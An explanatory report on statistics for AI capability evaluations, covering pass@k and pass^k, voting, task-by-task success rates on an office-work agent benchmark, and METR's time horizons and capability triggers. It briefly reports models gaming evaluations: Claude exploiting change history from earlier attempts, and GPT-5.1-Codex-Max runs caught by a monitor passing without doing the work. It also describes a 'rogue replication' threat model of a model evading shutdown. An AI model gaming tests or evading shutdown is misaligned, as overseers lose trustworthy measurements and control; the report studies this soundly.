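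These error rates depend on the model as well as the checker. On a set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, but 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. Evaluators therefore have to measure a checker's error rates again for each new model. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were nevertheless more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote them. The two findings are compatible because weak models write far more wrong programs.

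Accepting a wrong answer may also do harm. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Pass@k has no such penalty, so it suits tasks where the user can easily discard failures.

### Answers that can be compared

Majority voting needs no checker, but it is hard to use on many tasks because it requires comparable answers. For example, two successful attacks on a computer network may use different commands and leave the system in different states. An evaluator could reduce each attempt to a short result, such as a password the model has to recover, and count votes on that. The formula above treats all wrong answers as one group, but when wrong answers differ from one another, a right answer can win with less than half the votes.

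Majority voting cannot replace the ability to recognise a correct answer. In Iyengar's analysis of an older model, Llama-3-8B, on competition mathematics, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose to 98% with more attempts, but the share that majority voting got right stayed near 43%. On many problems, the model sometimes found the correct answer but gave a particular wrong one more often.

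### Attempts that don't affect one another

All the conversions assume that attempts are independent. Starting a fresh session doesn't guarantee independence if the test computer keeps traces of earlier runs. In some of its own evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at the change history left in the code repository by previous attempts. Shared faults can also make attempts fail together, for example when several runs exhaust the same memory.

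A weakness that the model has in every session lowers p but doesn't make the attempts dependent, so the formulas already account for it.

Dependence between attempts can change a verdict even when the average success rate stays the same, so applying the formula to the average can give the wrong result. Suppose a server fault makes all attempts at task 5 fail in one batch out of five, and the model succeeds 15% of the time in the other batches. The average is still 12%, but the chance of at least one success in ten falls from 72% to 64%, below the 67% requirement. Shared conditions have the opposite effect on pass^k. If a model's success rate on task 2 is 95% in half the batches and 75% in the rest, the average is still 85%, but the chance of ten successes in a row rises from 20% to 33%.

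Correlated errors also make voting less effective. Aksu estimates that n votes with an average correlation of γ are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Using several models therefore doesn't guarantee independent votes, because they can all fail on the same difficult items.

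The pass@k formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers can give a model notes on its earlier failures, and it may then do better than the formula predicts. Longer attempts can also help. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. A model that doesn't already know who the director is has to look up the name before it can search for the nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, repeating the attempt won't help. Ten one-hour attempts at a cyberattack may likewise achieve less than one ten-hour attempt, and the difference can't be calculated from the one-hour success rate.

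## An agent benchmark with twenty attempts per task

The conversion formulas work for a single task with a known success rate. In practice, evaluators have many tasks of differing difficulty and must estimate each success rate from a limited number of attempts. Thinkingbox-Bench, a test of AI models on office work, shows how much difference this makes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on the same 507 business tasks, for a total of 10,140 attempts per model.

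The models change hotel bookings, handle insurance claims, refund shoppers and fix employees' access to software. None of these tasks is dangerous, but the benchmark is still relevant to capability triggers because it has enough attempts per task to show how success rates vary between tasks, which a single average hides.

### Scoring an attempt

In each task, the model works as a support agent for a fictional company, such as a hotel chain or an online bank. It receives the company's policy manual, tools for reading and changing the company's records, and a request from a user. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the user and replies up to ten times, using a fixed list of facts. The first request often leaves out information the agent has to ask for.

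When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the only correct final state. The attempt fails if a record has a wrong value, a required change is missing, or the model has changed something it shouldn't have. In 30 of the tasks, the final message must also meet a requirement, such as not revealing confidential information about a hotel. The system restores the database before each attempt.

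In one failed attempt, an employee with read-only access to an administration panel asked for write access after a promotion. The policy manual required a new access request. The agent tried to grant the access directly, got an error because the employee already had some access, and never recovered. Li and colleagues classify about 80% of failures as cases where the agent doesn't recover from a tool error or a failed lookup.

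Many failed attempts look successful. Among 79,853 failed attempts by twelve of the models, 81% ended cleanly after the agent had changed at least one record, and in 67% the last tool response also contained no error. Someone who picked the best-looking of 20 attempts would often pick a failure, so retries would help them less than pass@20 suggests. Each failed attempt might also leave a wrong refund or booking behind.

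The simulated user words its replies differently from run to run, so p reflects variation in the conversation as well as in the agent. The simulated user also makes mistakes. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of 19,390 replies for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked.

### Similar averages, different spreads

The table shows the seven models with the highest single-attempt success rates. The last two columns give the number of tasks that each model never solved and the number that it solved on every attempt.

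| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Solved 0 of 20 times | Solved 20 of 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 79.09% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 91.12% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 22.00% | 86.79% | 67 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 25.36% | 88.56% | 58 | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 71.01% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 93.89% | 31 | 68 |
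| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 89.35% | 54 | 38 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are less than one percentage point apart on single attempts. But GPT-6 Astra solved only 129 of the 507 tasks on some attempts and not others, compared with 408 for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra comes fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20, while Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 of all 18 models.

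It is unclear why the two differ so much. GPT-6 Astra may interpret a policy the same way on every attempt, and so be right every time or wrong every time. Another possibility is that some tasks have a debatable "correct" final state, which a consistent model would miss on all 20 attempts. The researchers removed the ambiguous tasks they found, but probably missed some.

### Why an average can't go into the formula

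Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of all attempts. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, its chance of solving a given task 20 times in a row would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%. It would probably not have had a perfect record on any of the 507 tasks, but it had one on 241. Under the formula for pass@20 with the same 66.5% chance, the model would have solved practically every task at least once, but it never solved 106 of them.

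Using the average p in the formulas always makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high, unless every task has the same p. This happens because p^k curves upwards as p rises, so a few tasks with a very high p pull its average up, while 1 − (1 − p)^k curves the other way. To avoid these errors, evaluators have to apply the formula to each task and then average the results.

METR found a similar spread among tasks that take people about equally long. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour time horizon means something between being able to do half of all two-hour tasks and having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved about a third and sometimes solved the rest.

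Suppose the model has p = 0.5 on each task in the mixed third. In ten attempts per task, it would almost always solve each of those tasks at least once, but it would solve none of the impossible third, so pass@10 would be about 67%. Pass^10 would be about 33%, nearly all of it from the third that the model always solves. If every task instead had p = 0.5, pass@10 would be 99.9% and pass^10 would be 0.1%. The average success rate for a single attempt is 50% in both cases.

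The labels "always" and "never" are uncertain because METR normally runs each task only six times. A model with p = 0.9 on a task would succeed on all six attempts slightly more than half the time. In an extreme case where p was 0.9 on every "always" task and 0.1 on every "never" task, pass@10 would be 88% and pass^10 only 12%. The spread of success rates matters, but six attempts per task give only a rough estimate of it.

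### Different rules, different order

The choice of rule can change which of two models does better on a set of tasks, but not on a single task. With 20 attempts, pass@20 depends mostly on how many tasks have a p close to zero, and pass^20 on how many have a p close to one. A model with few tasks of either kind can therefore have a high pass@20 and a low pass^20.

Suppose the 507 tasks were steps in a cyberattack and a developer had to act once a model reached a certain score. Three possible triggers would catch different models:

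| Trigger | Models that reach it |
|---|---|
| Succeeds on at least 60% of single attempts | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol |
| Solves at least 90% of tasks once or more in 20 attempts | Kimi-K3, GPT-5.4 |
| Solves at least 40% of tasks on all 20 attempts | Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra |

No model reaches all three. Claude Opus 5 leads on single attempts but ranks ninth of the 18 models on pass@20. Kimi-K3 would be the greater concern for a developer worried about attackers who retry, and Claude Opus 5 for one worried about an attack that has to work the first time.

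In the main table, the 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 overlap for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, and for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, so chance could explain the difference within each pair. On pass@20, Kimi-K3's interval runs from 91.5% to 96.3% and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.0% to 75.1%, which is too large a gap to be explained by chance.

Further training can also move a model past one trigger without moving it closer to another. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on similar tasks, using the pass or fail verdict as the reward, and its single-attempt success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found no statistically significant difference in pass@5 or pass@20. The trained model was mostly more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. Its observed success rate rose on 69 of the 104 banking tasks and fell on 28.

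The results also matter for the Bookmark method, which needs a single order of difficulty. Travel bookings were the hardest of the five business areas for Claude Opus 5, with 50% of attempts succeeding, but the second easiest for Kimi-K3, with 62%. Requests from bank employees were the second easiest for Claude Opus 5, at 71%, and the hardest for Kimi-K3, at 41%. No single booklet order would therefore be right for both models.

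### Estimating pass@k from the attempts made

Suppose a model succeeds c times in N attempts at a task. The standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(N, k)

C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and is zero if n is smaller than k. Both formulas count groups of k attempts, as *τ-bench* does. They are unbiased, which means they would be right on average if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times.

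With two successes in 20, the estimate of pass@10 is 1 − 43,758/184,756, or 76%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the conversion formula gives 65%. If mastery requires 67%, the model meets the threshold by the first calculation and misses it by the second. Neither conclusion would be reliable, because two successes in 20 are compatible with a p anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

When k and N are both 20, the estimate of pass^k is zero for a task with 19 successes, the same as for a task with none. Li and colleagues therefore used (c/20)^20 for each task, which gives 36% for 19 successes. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this alternative is too high on average. For a task with a true p of 95%, pass^20 is 36%, but the alternative would average about 52% over many repeated tests.

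Kimi-K3's pass^20 is listed as 17.60%, but it solved only 68 of 507 tasks (13.4%) on all twenty attempts. Claude Opus 5's 47.53% matches 241 out of 507, so that figure seems to be the plain share of tasks it solved on every attempt. The counts in the last column of the main table are therefore safer for comparing models.

Each attempt must also be a complete, separate try at the task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation code that breaks this rule by treating the software tests run on one program as if they were separate attempts. A program that passed four of ten tests would get a pass@5 of 98%, even though it failed the task. The paper's evidence comes mostly from synthetic data. In a small trial on five real software tasks, an agent's programs passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task.

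### What a handful of attempts can show

An evaluator who has set RP67 as the standard wants to know whether a model's p on a task is above 67%. Six successes in six attempts aren't enough to show this by the usual 5% standard, because a model with a p of exactly 67% would achieve them 9% of the time (0.67^6). Eight successes in eight attempts would be enough, since the chance falls to 4%. With 20 attempts, at least 18 successes are needed, which such a model would achieve only 1.9% of the time. A threshold of 17 would be too low, because it would reach that 6.4% of the time.

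The table gives the lowest or highest p still compatible with a result at the 5% level, and what this p would mean over ten attempts.

| Result on one task | p could still be | Over ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | as high as 39% | pass@10 as high as 99% |
| 0 of 20 | as high as 13.9% | pass@10 as high as 78% |
| 0 of 100 | as high as 3.0% | pass@10 as high as 26% |
| 6 of 6 | as low as 61% | pass^10 as low as 0.7% |
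| 18 of 20 | as low as 72% | pass^10 as low as 4% |
| 20 of 20 | as low as 86% | pass^10 as low as 22% |

Even 20 failures in a row can't show that a model's pass@10 is below 67%, because a success probability of only 10.5% per attempt is enough to reach that level. Twenty successes in a row are even weaker evidence that its pass^10, the probability that ten attempts all succeed, is above 67%. Showing that takes 75 straight successes.

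Many results don't show whether p is above or below 67%. With six attempts, only zero or one success shows that p is below 67%, and even six successes don't show that it is above. With 20 attempts, nine or fewer successes show that p is below 67% and 18 or more show that it is above, but 10 to 17 successes show neither.

A developer's policy therefore needs to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer has to act only once testing shows that p is above 67%, six successes in six attempts wouldn't require it to act. If it has to act unless testing shows that p is below 67%, two successes in six would require it to act. With so few attempts, this choice can matter more than whether the threshold is 67% or 80%.

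Evaluators differ in how many attempts they make per task. METR makes six. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work with 480 tasks, uses eight and reports pass@1, pass@8 and pass^8. Bjarnason and colleagues made ten on each of their 500 software tasks, and complain that other researchers rarely state their number of runs.

Results on many tasks can support conclusions that results on a single task can't. Claude Opus 5 failed all 20 attempts on 106 tasks, and any one of these might have a p above 10.5%. But the model failed at least once on 266 tasks, and if p were 10.5% on all of them, it would fail all 20 attempts on only about 29. Most of the 106 must therefore have a p below 10.5%, though we can't tell which ones from these results.

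### More attempts or more tasks

An average score is uncertain for two reasons. Each task gets a limited number of attempts, and the benchmark contains a limited number of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two with a standard result from statistics:

variance of the average score = (V + W/N)/M

M is the number of tasks and N is the number of attempts at each. V is the variance of p across tasks, so it is zero if every task is equally hard for the model. W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much the outcome varies when the model repeats the same task. More attempts per task reduce only the W term, while more tasks reduce both terms.

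The standard errors that Li and colleagues report are enough to estimate V and W. For Claude Opus 5, V is about 0.18 and W about 0.04, so differences between tasks account for roughly four fifths of the variation in single attempts. For Kimi-K3, V is about 0.12 and W about 0.13, so differences between tasks account for about half.

If the aim is to predict Claude Opus 5's average on other business tasks of the same kind, the standard error would be about 2.1 percentage points with one attempt per task. Twenty attempts reduce it to 1.9, and even unlimited attempts would leave it at about 1.9, so nearly all of the extra computing was wasted for this purpose. When measuring the average on these 507 tasks alone, the differences between tasks no longer count as uncertainty, and the standard error with twenty attempts is only about 0.2 points.

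Evaluators can badly overstate their precision if they confuse a model's performance on a benchmark's own tasks with its performance on tasks in general. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, a model attempts each of 20 tasks 20 times. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points for performance on tasks in general, but the correct figure is 7.3 points.

For a capability trigger, the right balance between tasks and attempts depends on what the tasks represent. If they are a sample of the many attacks a criminal might try, a developer should spend its budget on more tasks. If the trigger depends on a model mastering one task, such as a complete attack on a realistic network, only more attempts at that task will help.

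### Bayesian estimates

A confidence bound gives the values of p that are compatible with the results, but not how likely each value is. Bayesian methods can calculate those probabilities if the evaluator first states how plausible each value was before the test. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a uniform prior, which treats every p from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After c successes in N attempts, the best estimate of p is then (c + 1)/(N + 2).

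With this prior, if a model succeeds in all six of six attempts, there is a 94% chance that its p is above 67%. After 18 successes in 20, the chance is 98.6%. After no successes in 20, the estimate of p is 4.5% instead of zero, and the expected pass@10 is 32%. A cautious developer may find that 32% more useful than the unbiased estimate of pass@10, which is zero.

The expected pass@10 also depends heavily on the prior. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values near 0% and 100% and lowers the expected pass@10 after 20 failures from 32% to 18%. The results on Thinkingbox-Bench suggest that such values are common, at least for models such as GPT-6 Astra, so a uniform prior may not be the best choice. A developer could instead base the prior on an earlier version of the same model, which Hariri and colleagues suggest as one way to get accurate results from fewer attempts.

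Hariri and colleagues recommend replacing pass@k with their own method because pass@k gives unstable rankings. They ran eleven models 80 times on four sets of competition mathematics problems and checked how many attempts each method needed before its ranking settled. On one set, their method needed about 27 attempts on average and pass@k about 49. On two others, the pass@k ranking often never settled.

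The comparison is less damaging to pass@k than it looks, because it treated the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts as correct. With a uniform prior, the paper's own method always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, while pass@k measures something else. On Thinkingbox-Bench, ranking models by pass@20 gives a different order because the models differ in how many tasks they can solve at all, and more attempts wouldn't remove that difference. The advice to report an interval and not to name a winner when two intervals overlap is sensible under any criterion.

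### Predicting more attempts than the evaluator made

An attacker might make a thousand attempts at a task that an evaluator could run only 20 times. The standard estimate of pass@k is undefined when k is larger than N, the number of attempts the evaluator ran, so the evaluator has to extrapolate.

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that adding tasks doesn't solve this problem. If an evaluator runs the model once on each task and half of the attempts succeed, pass@2 is 75% if p is 50% on every task, but only 50% if the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The evaluator couldn't distinguish these cases even with a million tasks, but could with a second attempt at each task.

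The same problem occurs with more attempts per task. With n attempts, the success counts determine the average of p across tasks, the average of p², and so on up to p^n. Pass@k for k greater than n also depends on the averages of higher powers, which the counts usually don't fully determine. The proof treats the tasks as random draws from a larger pool and uses only the overall distribution of success counts.

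To see how much doubt remains in practice, Singh and Singh used public data in which older Llama models had attempted mathematics and programming problems 10,000 times each. They calculated how precisely they could have predicted the results of 1,000 attempts per problem from only 16, given unlimited similar problems. For one model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the 16 attempts showed only that the share still unsolved after 1,000 could have been from 0.003% to 7.6%. In the full data, the share was 3.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to 3.1% to 3.2%. Across four combinations of model and problem set, the upper end of the range at 16 attempts was between 1.5 and 2,600 times the lower end.

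An evaluator can get a single forecast by assuming a distribution for p across tasks. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume a beta distribution, a family of curves that can have one peak in the middle or be highest at both ends. They choose the curve that best fits the success counts and calculate pass@k from it.

Kazdan and colleagues prefer this to the common practice of fitting a trend line to pass@1, pass@2 and so on, then extending it. All the points on such a line come from the same attempts, so an unlucky run shifts many of them together. The trend at small k may also come from moderately hard tasks, while results at large k depend almost entirely on the hardest ones. For the same reason, the researchers use most of their attempts on tasks the model hasn't solved yet. Finding out whether p is 25% or 75%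 on a task barely changes the estimate of pass@1000, which is close to 100% either way. In tests against 10,000 real attempts per problem, their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods.

The forecasts still depend on the assumed curve. Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to 64 attempts per problem and predicted the share of problems that would remain unsolved after 1,000. On three of the four combinations, the forecast was somewhat too high, which would make a model look slightly less capable than it was. On the fourth, a set of school mathematics problems, the forecast was 0.001% and the actual share was about 0.2%. Nearly all of the failures there came from one very hard problem, which the smooth curve did not account for.

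A safer approach is to report a range that makes no assumption about the curve. Singh and Singh give one that uses only the share of tasks a model has never solved. More attempts can't increase that share, so its current value is the upper limit, and a short calculation gives a lower limit. Claude Opus 5 left 21% of the Thinkingbox tasks unsolved after 20 attempts. If the 507 tasks are a random sample of similar work, its pass@100 on such work could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. Without assuming something about the hardest tasks, a developer whose trigger allowed for 100 attempts would need to run each task at least 100 times to narrow this range much.

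## METR's 50% and 80% time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

A benchmark average depends on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark contains. METR's time horizon deals with this by relating a model's success rate to how long the tasks take a person. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In November 2025, METR published 50% and 80% time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, and argued that OpenAI's models were unlikely to become dangerous in two ways over the next six months. OpenAI has since released much more capable models, but the evaluation still shows how a success percentage can inform a judgement about risk.

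### From human working time to a success curve

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. They know little about the project in advance, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes two hours for a new hire rather than for someone who already knows the code.

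The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than the ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, the evaluators use estimates.

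The model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the evaluators fit a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability, and β is the number of logits the model loses each time the tasks double in length. Solving for the length at which success falls to a chosen rate q gives the horizon:

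log₂(horizon) = (α − ln(q/(1 − q)))/β

At q = 50% the logit is zero, so the 50% horizon depends only on α/β. A higher q gives a shorter horizon.

METR's tasks are ordered by how long they take people, much as the questions in a Bookmark booklet are ordered by difficulty. A Bookmark panel starts with a question and finds how able an examinee must be to have a 67% chance of answering it correctly, whereas METR starts with a model's known results and finds the task length at which its chance of success drops to 50% or 80%. However, a booklet's order normally comes from examinees' own answers, and tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AI models.

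*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for models. Overall, human time predicted difficulty well. But between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rose with human time, so ranking tasks in that range by human time puts them in a nearly arbitrary order of difficulty.

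Nguyen and Fithian also measured how often a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. This happened in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if every task of a given length had the success rate shown on the curve. METR's finding that GPT-5 always solved some tasks of about two hours and never solved others is therefore part of a wider pattern. An 80% horizon mostly describes the share of tasks of that length that a model can do, and is less informative about how reliably it does any one of them.

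### The November 2025 results

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks, from very short software tasks to AI research problems that take people many hours. Each attempt could use up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), although tokens beyond the first 5 million made only a modest difference.

| Horizon | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 95% confidence interval | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
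| 50% | 2h 42m | 75m to 5h 50m | 2h 17m |
| 80% | about 30m | 9m to 80m | 26m |

The 80% horizon is less certain. The top of its interval is about nine times the bottom, compared with less than five times for the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon must be shorter than the 50% horizon even though their intervals overlap slightly, because any success curve that falls as tasks get longer crosses 80% before it crosses 50%.

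The 50% figure depends on how the evaluators treated cheating. In some runs, the model got a passing score without properly doing the task. An AI monitor searched 385 runs and flagged 27, and staff read those and confirmed 14 as cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the 50% horizon from about 3h 48m to about 2h 45m and the upper end of its interval from ten hours to six. The 14 runs were only 4% of those searched, but the set has few long tasks, so a handful of results on them can move the horizon a lot.

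Rescoring the cheating runs as failures seems right for a measure of what a model can do, since a run that fools the scoring program hasn't finished the work. But some other failures were spurious, because seven tasks were ambiguous or required something the model couldn't access. Excluding those tasks raised the 50% horizon to 3h 28m. Also counting the cheating runs as successes gave about 5h 15m, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR warns that excluding tasks this way biases the estimate upwards, because its staff looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs.

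The software around the model also affected the result. The 50% horizon was below an hour with OpenAI's Codex software instead of METR's, although for technical reasons the task set wasn't exactly the same.

### The two-thirds horizon and the delay between triggers

METR does not report a horizon at the Bookmark method's two thirds, but it follows from the other two. The logit of 80% (ln 4, or 1.386) is exactly twice that of two thirds (ln 2, or 0.693). In the horizon formula, the two-thirds horizon therefore lies halfway between the 50% and 80% horizons on a logarithmic scale, which makes it their geometric mean:

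√(162 minutes × 30 minutes) ≈ 70 minutes

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon was 5.4 times as long as its 80% horizon, a gap of about 2.43 doublings. Dividing 1.386, the log-odds of 80% success, by 2.43 gives a β of 0.57, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by about 43%.

The time a model developer would need to close this gap depends on how fast horizons grow. In its original study, METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months over the long run and about every four months more recently. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell between the two trends. The table shows how much later a capability trigger at a fixed task length would fire if it required a success rate above 50%.

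| Success rate required | Horizon | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2h 42m | 0 | none | none |
| Two thirds | about 70m | 1.2 | 5 months | 8.5 months |
| 80% | about 30m | 2.4 | 10 months | 17 months |

For example, suppose a developer has to act once its model can do tasks that take a person eight hours. If "can do" means a 50% success rate, the developer has to act when the model's 50% horizon reaches eight hours, but if it means 80%, the developer can wait until the 50% horizon reaches about 43 hours. The dispute over how to count the 14 cheating runs matters less, since counting them differently moved the 50% horizon by less than half a doubling, or two to three months of progress.

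The delays assume that β stays the same as models improve, and it may not. In February 2026, early estimates of the time horizons for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. These are 3.8 doublings apart, which would make the delay 15 months at the faster pace and 27 months at the slower one.

Some of the change may come from the method. In a note published by METR, one of the method's creators explains that a two-parameter curve can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at tasks it rarely solves, the whole curve flattens, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall. A model might therefore improve yet move further from a developer's 80% trigger. The note describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought and recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

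Nguyen and Fithian fitted such curves and tested them on held-out groups of tasks. The curves predicted success better than the straight-line version on every measure they used, including those for the 80% horizon. They conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon is at the upper end of the 3-to-30-minute range. An 80% horizon could grow quickly through that range and more slowly after it, so the delay between a 50% trigger and an 80% trigger probably depends on the task length at which they are set. The geometric-mean rule is also exact only for the straight-line version.

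### How a 20-hour projection entered the risk argument

METR considered two threats. The first is that AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise makes progress accelerate rapidly. The second is "rogue replication", in which a model gets the computers and money it needs to run independently and avoids being shut down. Since either could happen before a model's public release, METR wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI might develop over the next six months.

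METR based its projections on the trend in OpenAI's earlier models. It randomly resampled the data many times, estimated how fast horizons had been growing and where GPT-5.1-Codex-Max stood, and projected each estimate forward. It moved the starting point back by 60 days because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release. Only 2.5% of the projections exceeded 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most extrapolations of the trend would stay below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its conservative limit after OpenAI shared confidential information.

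It argued that even a 50% horizon of 20 hours would not be enough for either threat. A model at that level would fail at least half the time on tasks of more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, or five hours, so the model would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks such as building a strong player for a new board game. The ratio between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% and 80% horizons was 5.4, which would make the 80% horizon only 3.7 hours, so assuming a ratio of four was slightly cautious.

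The rest of the argument concerned work outside the benchmark. Models that could solve many hour-long coding tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a METR study from early 2025, experienced programmers gained little or nothing from AI tools, even though models at the time had 50% horizons of about an hour. A tenfold speed-up would require people to stop checking most of the code, because reading and correcting it probably takes more than a tenth of the time it takes to write. Rogue replication would require a model to work reliably while people tried to detect and stop it.

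The 20-hour figure was the limit of a projection, not a capability trigger. METR did not claim that a model would become dangerous at 20 hours, and OpenAI had no duty to act at that point. A trigger would need an estimate of the horizon at which the threats become realistic, which the evaluation didn't give. METR also said that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing could break the trend. It relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's capabilities.

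Later evidence is broadly consistent with the part of the argument about research speed. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. By then, leading models had 50% horizons well beyond 20 hours. The comparison is loose, because overall progress can speed up less than the work of individual researchers, and it offers limited reassurance. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, responded to the estimate by moving their expected date for AI that can replace the best human researchers to 2027. The public also can't check much of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration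 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Taking the best agent on each task

A test can't measure long horizons if its hardest tasks are too easy or too faulty. To find the longest horizon its tasks could measure, METR constructed a hypothetical "composite" agent that performs as well on each task as the best real agent did. Its 50% horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. Both figures are below the 20-hour limit in the risk argument, so the test couldn't have reliably shown that a model had reached it.

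METR calls the composite's horizon heavily biased upwards because the composite chooses the luckiest agent after seeing the results. Suppose ten agents each have a 50% chance of succeeding at a task and attempt it six times. On average, the highest-scoring agent will succeed on about 80% of its attempts, even though all ten are equally good. Some of the winning runs may also have involved cheating. METR doubts that anyone could build a real composite that performs nearly as well as this horizon suggests with only one attempt per task.

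An attacker who can run several models and recognise a success might get closer to the ten-hour figure, because they don't need to know beforehand which model will work. The figure is still a poor estimate of what such an attacker could achieve, because it mixes real differences between agents with luck. An evaluator could separate the two by choosing the best agent for each task from one set of runs and measuring its success rate on a fresh set.

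### Why METR distrusts very long and very reliable horizons

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, its 50% time horizon depends on the few it still fails.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a larger ratio than the one between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% and 80% horizons. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

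Analysis choices also matter more as the test runs out of hard tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted people's failed attempts at tasks, which METR leaves out. This made the tasks count as longer and raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A trigger set at a fixed number of hours is therefore quite sensitive to how evaluators time people, but the delay between a 50% trigger and an 80% trigger is not.

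Time horizons at very high success rates are hard to measure. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's β of 0.57, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report such figures. It would need many more tasks, all very short, and such tasks are hard to design and hard to time people on. A few faulty tasks could also determine the result.

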